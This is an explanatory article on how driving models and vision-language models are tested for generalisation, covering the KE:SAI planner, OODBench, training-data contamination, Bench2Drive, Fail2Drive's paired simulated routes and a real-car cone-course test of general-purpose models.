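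In November 2026, the research organisation KE:SAI released a planner that uses the same weights on six benchmarks. It is a small camera-based network with 68 million parameters and no language model. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, including about 1,650 from Physical AI and 124 from nuPlan. KE:SAI reports that it performs about as well on each benchmark as the best published planner trained under the same conditions. This comparison excludes planners tuned to the benchmark, so the result does not show that it matches them.

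The training recipe is meant to stop the network from simply keeping its current speed or steering towards the markers that show the route, even when one lies off the road. The network first learns to recognise the scene without its speed or the markers. It receives its speed in a second stage and the markers in a third, where the trainers drop each of the three markers 91% of the time. About 75% of the training examples in that stage therefore have no markers (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

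Using the same weights on every benchmark rules out tuning to each one, but the test data can still resemble the training data. AlpaSim, one of the benchmarks, is a simulator whose scenes come from Physical AI and nuPlan, the planner's two main training sources. The evaluation therefore tests versatility, but only partly tests zero-shot generalisation.

### Unusual objects in familiar datasets

Familiar datasets can contain things that models rarely get right, even though a held-out dataset may consist mostly of ordinary cars on ordinary roads. OODBench tests models on these difficult cases from familiar datasets. Lin and colleagues took its images from COCO and LVIS, which contain everyday photographs, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes. The nuScenes images come from the front camera at 6,019 moments in the validation set.

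CLIP and BLIP-2, the two models that picked out the unusual objects, flagged an object if its label fitted the image very poorly or another label fitted better. Lin and colleagues call objects that only one model flagged "simple" and those that both flagged "hard". For each object, they asked whether the image contained it and whether the image did not contain it, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

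| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o lost 27 points on the same dataset. The drop was that large because hard items were selected, but a familiar source clearly does not guarantee familiar content. A distant pedestrian half hidden by a van in Boston may be harder for a VLM than a clearly visible one in a country it has never seen, and a test that varies only the dataset could miss this difference.

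### Whether the model has already seen the test data

The main objection to all these tests is that they leave a dataset out of only the last stage of training. Each VLM was first trained on web material that may include the public driving datasets. If the underlying model has already learned nuScenes, both copies in the comparison benefit, and the gap between them shrinks. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model generalises well or that it saw the dataset in earlier training.

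Having seen street photographs from nuScenes before a test helps a model little. Having seen them with their labels helps more, and having seen a benchmark's own questions and answers helps most. Path planning is probably the least exposed task, since pictures on the web seldom come with the car's next positions, but question answering has no such protection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average error of 1.45 m on nuScenes before its driving training, which is worse than driving straight on at the current speed. Whatever it had seen of nuScenes had not taught it the paths.

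If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test dataset's file names, near-identical images and the text of its questions. Lin and colleagues checked OODBench less strictly. They took unusual image-and-label pairs from COCO's training portion, selected in the same way as their test items, and counted how many had a match in each open model's training data. A model passed if the share of matches was at most 5%, even at the upper end of the margin of error. Of the 50 models, 49 passed, and they calculate from this that at least 89% of comparable models would pass.

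That calculation treats the 50 models as independent, but many open models are trained on the same public datasets. The check covered COCO, so it does not show whether any of the models had been trained on nuScenes.

Lin and colleagues had only indirect evidence for closed models. GPT-4o and Gemini lose about as much accuracy on the unusual items as the open models do, which the researchers take as a sign that the items are equally unfamiliar to all the models. This inference is weak because a model can fail on a hard picture it has seen before.

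Outsiders can look for signs of exposure in several ways. They can record new drives on the same streets with the same kind of camera, write questions by the same method, and compare scores. A much higher score on the old questions would suggest that the model had seen them, provided the new ones are no harder. They can also give a model a question without its answer options and check whether it reproduces the original ones. Signs of exposure can also appear by accident, as when Alpamayo-1.5 answered a question from an unrelated benchmark with an object reference in DriveLM's format. None of these methods can prove that a model has not seen a dataset. Only the developer's records could do that, and publishing a model's weights is not enough. KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA has released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but not the 80,000 hours of driving it was trained on.

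### Private and newly made tests

A more dependable remedy is to use test data that no model can have seen. The KITScenes team published its test set for a limited time and without a training set. The AlpaSim challenge goes further by keeping its test scenes private. According to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), entrants submit their models and the organisers run them on thousands of scenes from ten countries, including Japan, Singapore, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The scenes never leave the organisers' computers, and each team gets the same fixed number of official attempts, which limits how much it can learn about the test by trial and error.

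Private scenes prevent a model from memorising the test, but they can still come from the same source as its training data. AlpaSim's two tracks use Physical AI and nuPlan, and the organisers encourage entrants to train on the public parts of both. An entrant's model may therefore have trained on footage from the same cameras, and perhaps from some of the same cities. Secrecy also makes a benchmark's flaws harder for outsiders to find. They could find the lopsided answers in DriveLM only because the questions were public.

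A test can also be new because someone has just built it. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench* lets general-purpose models control a real Toyota Corolla on a course of traffic cones, with a person ready to brake. Web data collected before the course was laid out could not include it. Each model gets up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so only the first is zero-shot with respect to the course. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. Records of the runs are now online, so later models may be trained on them.

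## Tests in which the model drives

Errors too small to matter in an open-loop score can build up in closed loop until the car leaves its lane. Suppose a model steers one degree too far to the left at 10 m/s. After three seconds and 30 m, the car is about half a metre off course. nuScenes tests score six positions over those three seconds, and the average error is 0.3 m, about as good as the best planners on that dataset. In open loop the error has no further effect, but in closed loop the car keeps drifting. After 50 m it is almost 0.9 m too far left, enough for a car 1.8 m wide to touch the line of a 3.5 m lane. The camera now shows a view that careful human drivers seldom record, so the model's next command may be worse than its last.

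Open-loop error can also rank a worse plan above a better one. KE:SAI points out that a change of speed within the lane can produce a larger error than a swerve off the road. If the human drove at 10 m/s and the model plans a steady 8 m/s in the same lane, the average error is 3.5 m. A path that drifts off the road and ends 3 m to the side has an average error of about 1.75 m.

The effect of further training on recordings is therefore hard to predict. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports how often a car passed a point of conflict without an event that ended the run. After further open-loop training, AutoVLA's rate fell from 59.5% to 22.7%, while ReCogDrive's rose from 15.3% to 42.9%. Two rounds of closed-loop training brought AutoVLA to 78.5% and ReCogDrive to 85.9%. A third model, LAW, initially had a perfect record in the ordinary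 control scenarios because it hardly moved, with a progress score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From words to steering

Bench2Drive, on which a planner driving from memory did badly, covers 44 types of situation, such as merging into traffic, on 220 short routes. Besides the driving score, it reports a success rate, the share of routes the car completes without a violation.

A VLM that only answers questions cannot take this test because it gives no steering commands. In *BENCH2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) addressed this by adding a general-purpose model that converts the driving VLM's written instructions into values for steering, throttle and brake. The four driving VLMs they tested completed between 2.7% and 13.0% of the routes. One of them, DriveLM's model, completed at most 10.5%, although a version of it got 95.6% of DriveLM's perception questions right in the tests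 by Xie and colleagues.

Bad decisions only partly explain these low scores. Dolphins completed 10.0% of the routes with one translating model and 2.7% with another. Instructions can also lack detail, since "keep going straight" can be the correct answer to a benchmark question without specifying a speed. When Zhang and colleagues let DriveLM's model add a speed to its instructions, its success rate rose from 9.1% to 12.5%.

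The same four VLMs also steered small robot cars around a model road layout, with average completion rates of 30% to 86%. They only had to follow a lane on simple routes, so a test with a real vehicle is evidently not always harder than one in simulation.

SimLingo, a VLM that uses one front camera, outputs a path directly and can also describe the scene and its planned actions in words. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without these descriptions. Generating them improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. The team then trained a small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should generate language, which raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. A network trained for another VLA raised it only to 71.6%, so the frames where language helps seem to depend partly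 on the model.

Bench2Drive is itself narrow. Its average score does not show differences between skills. SimLingo, for example, succeeded on 81.7% of the emergency-braking routes but only 53.8% of the merging routes. Some skills also have few routes. Most published scores for giving way are exact multiples of ten, which suggests that only about ten routes test that skill.

Short routes also leave little time for errors to accumulate. SimLingo's driving score drops from 85 on Bench2Drive to 22 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with much longer routes. The score of HiP-AD, a planner with six cameras, drops from 87 to 7. A longer route gives more chances for infractions, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse driving per kilometre. But the extra length alone does not explain why HiP-AD is slightly ahead of SimLingo on the short routes and far behind on the long ones.

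### One hundred pairs of routes

A more basic problem is that researchers often test models on the same types of CARLA scenario used to train them. A model may have learned to change lane whenever it sees CARLA's standard roadworks sign, without any general idea of an obstacle. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses an ordinary CARLA scenario and the other makes a single change to it, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal.

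The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario. All the routes are in one large simulated town with residential, industrial and rural areas, and they average 219 m. Teams may not train on the new scenarios, but they may start from a model trained on general web data. To check that the changed routes are passable, the researchers extended a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator. This driver succeeded on 95.3% of them.

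They combine the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model with a driving score of 90 and a success rate of 10% gets 18, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A model therefore cannot score well by collecting partial credit on routes it never completes properly.

The table gives the harmonic means, averaged over three runs of every route. SimLingo and Orion are the two models based on VLMs.

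| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | one camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| TCP | one camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
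| Rule-based driver | exact simulator data | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

SimLingo and TransFuser++ are level on the familiar routes, so a test with only those routes would not distinguish them. On the changed routes, TransFuser++ is ahead by about 5 points. That lead is somewhat uncertain because the success rates behind it, 61.1% and 55.0%, are based on 100 routes and each have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, depending on how similar the three runs of each route are. SimLingo's drop in success rate, from 79.3% to 55.0%, is too large for chance to explain.

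Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that starting from a VLM does not necessarily help a model to generalise. One of them, Renz, is also SimLingo's first author, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against that model. TransFuser++ and SimLingo also use different sensors, so the result does not show that language training does harm.

Orion's score falls the least among the seven learned models, but it started from a lower score than SimLingo's. SimLingo's score falls further and is still 14 points higher than Orion's on the changed routes. A carmaker that chose between them by generalisation gap alone would therefore pick the model with the lower score.

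Orion's driving score drops from 77.8 on Bench2Drive to 53.0 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, which use ordinary CARLA scenarios. The deliberate changes then lower it by less than 2 more points. SimLingo loses only 2.5 points between Bench2Drive and the familiar routes. Orion may be sensitive to the roads, the traffic or the mix of scenarios in the new town, but both routes in a pair share these, so the gap between their scores cannot reflect that sensitivity.

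### Blocked roads and painted walls

The size of the fall depends heavily on the type of change. The table gives the harmonic mean on the changed routes, with the relative fall in brackets.

| Type of change | SimLingo | TransFuser++ |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | 31.2 (−64%) | 47.2 (−44%) |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | 45.9 (−32%) | 40.4 (−31%) |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down, such as an animal | 71.1 (−9%) | 77.0 (−8%) |
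| Distraction to ignore, such as roadworks in another lane | 86.8 (−6%) | 93.7 (−2%) |

If the pairs had included more distractions and fewer blocked roads, the same models would have appeared to generalise well. SimLingo scores higher than TransFuser++ when it has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, so TransFuser++ is not better at everything.

In the blocked-road scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales cover the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7%, and in one case it detected a vehicle in its path but planned to continue at full speed. Alpamayo-1.5 also detected an obstacle without braking for it. A question about what was on the road would not have revealed this fault in TransFuser++ or Alpamayo-1.5.

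In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocks the road, and in four of the five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four models with the best scores on familiar routes, and all four scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. In another case it reacted to the wall but crashed trying to change lane around it. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures distance and is unaffected by the picture. Five cases are very few, and real drivers hardly ever meet such a wall, so the result is of little use for estimating accident rates. It is good evidence, however, that TransFuser++ does not treat a solid surface in its lidar data as a sufficient reason to stop.

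A more realistic scenario has a small group of pedestrians walking along the lane ahead. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It slowed down, but its written explanation often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. In training, it had apparently learned phrases for following a vehicle but not for following people on foot.

Some failures depend on the scoring rule as well as the driving. When snow or stickers partly covered a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of cases. SimLingo still recognised the signs and stopped, but farther from the line than CARLA's rules allow.

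### What a pair of routes can isolate

Let *L* be the effect of a route's location and traffic on the score, and *C* the effect of the deliberate change. The familiar route in a pair gives *L* and the changed route gives *L* + *C*, so subtraction leaves *C*. In a broad collection of scenes, the unusual cases come from other places, with effects *L*₂ instead of *L*₁. The difference between the two scores is then

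(*L*₂ + *C*) − *L*₁ = *C* + (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

and the collection gives no way to separate the two parts. This is why low scores on VLADBench or in a foreign country have so many possible explanations.

The paired roadworks scenarios can show which object a model relies on. Removing the main warning sign from an otherwise similar site lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33.2 to 0, and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0 relied on the traffic cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when they were removed, even though the large sign was still there. A collection of roadworks from twelve countries might include a few sites without signs, but those sites would also differ in layout, traffic and light, so nobody could tell which difference had caused a crash.

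Some pairs isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better than others. For the blocked road, the picture wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle, so comparing it with the changed route shows that the obstacle caused the failure, but not how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity. Waiting at a blocked road is also harder than driving along an empty one, although the rule-based driver's high score proves that it is possible. A better control would be a kind of blocked road that appeared in the models' training, but that training contained only obstacles that a car can drive around.

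Pairs also test only the changes their designers thought of. A large collection of real scenes can contain a problem no designer would have imagined, and researchers can then build a pair to find its cause. With pairs, researchers can study unfamiliar cases while keeping the main advantage of a narrow benchmark, a precise comparison under constant conditions.

### What simulation leaves out

Because CARLA's images are only roughly realistic and its road users follow scripts, Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is debatable, since a model trained on real images might fail in CARLA because the graphics differ from its training data, yet still drive well on real roads.

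Training in the simulator may also have caused some of the weaknesses found in the tests. In the current version of CARLA's scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the situation, so a model can learn that any pedestrian is about to step into the road. Real recordings also include many people who simply stand on the pavement. The models in Fail2Drive learned to drive in CARLA from a small set of objects, and training on real roads might have prevented some of their mistakes. Their drops in performance therefore do not predict how much worse a VLA trained on real recordings would drive in an unfamiliar city.

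AlpaSim, the simulator built on real recordings, has more realistic images. KE:SAI reports that its small planner, which has no language model, did better there than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The planner's training data resembles the test, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar places, but it does show that good closed-loop driving does not require a large model with language.

### A real car on one course

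DrivingBench avoids the problem of unrealistic images by using a real car, but it tests far fewer situations. Ramabadran and colleagues marked out a 127 m course with cones in an empty car park. The course has a left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, and ends in a parking area marked by blue cones. The model requests images from the car's front cameras and sends commands that set the steering, the speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car keeps moving while the model processes, and brakes when a command's duration ends. An attempt fails if the car leaves the course or is about to hit something.

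Four general-purpose models took part in September 2026. After each failure, the model had to reflect on its mistakes before trying again in the same conversation. The figures show how far each attempt got along the course.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
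| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The public leaderboard lists only these four models. Astra's successful run is evidence of generalisation, since the model probably had no special training for driving. It reached the finishing area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to need well under a minute.

One success refutes the claim that a general model cannot do this at all, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often one would succeed. Each model had only one independent trial, because later attempts drew on earlier ones, and one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

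Most of the differences between the other three models, Fable, Grok and Sol, come from the first corner. Eight of the eleven attempts ended there because the models misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. Fable made this mistake twice, then read the line correctly and got almost halfway round. The three models might have scored quite differently on a course that began with a clearer corner. As with the Japanese stop sign, a low score may reflect a single confusion that happens to count heavily in the test.

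The results also depend on the scoring rule, which counts progress only while the car is within 4 m of the middle of the course. On its first attempt, Astra swung up to 5.4 m wide before recovering. A 3 m limit would have reduced its score for that attempt from 49% to 17%.

Reaction time is part of the test, unlike in a question-and-answer benchmark. The median delay between a model's previous action and its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for Astra and 22.2 seconds for Fable. Astra's car typically travelled about 4 m between the last camera image and the new command taking effect. Fable's commands often ran out before it issued the next one, so the car stopped. Stopping made the turns harder, because the wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a steering change from standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. Each model also ran in its own company's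 or partner's coding application, at medium reasoning effort, so the scores reflect the combination of model, software and settings.

The car and the instructions also made the task harder. At its usual maximum steering angle, the car had a turning radius of about 16 m, so a late correction could not save an attempt. The instructions stated that a 90-degree turn at 1 m/s would take about 60 seconds, but at the measured radius it would have taken about 25.

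Astra drove more carefully after its first failure. It proposed driving at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends, kept to those speeds on the second attempt, and looked at the cameras 33 times instead of 13. Sol also diagnosed its mistake correctly, which would have earned it credit on a written test. Before its third attempt, it wrote that it would ignore the colours of the cones and treat the continuous line as the left edge of the lane. But it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed in the same place.

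Astra had already seen about half the course by its second attempt. It may have learned how the car responds, which would help on any course, or only where the bends were. Running the second attempt on a mirror image of the course would help to separate these explanations.

The designers treat the experiment as a first step. Kowal (2026), in *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód*, an article in the Polish technology magazine CHIP, reports that they did not set out to show that general models are ready to drive by themselves. They plan more independent trials and longer, harder courses. More cone courses would still leave out most of what makes public roads difficult. In this experiment, the cones stood still, the car never went faster than 3 m/s, and there were no other road users, traffic lights or signs.
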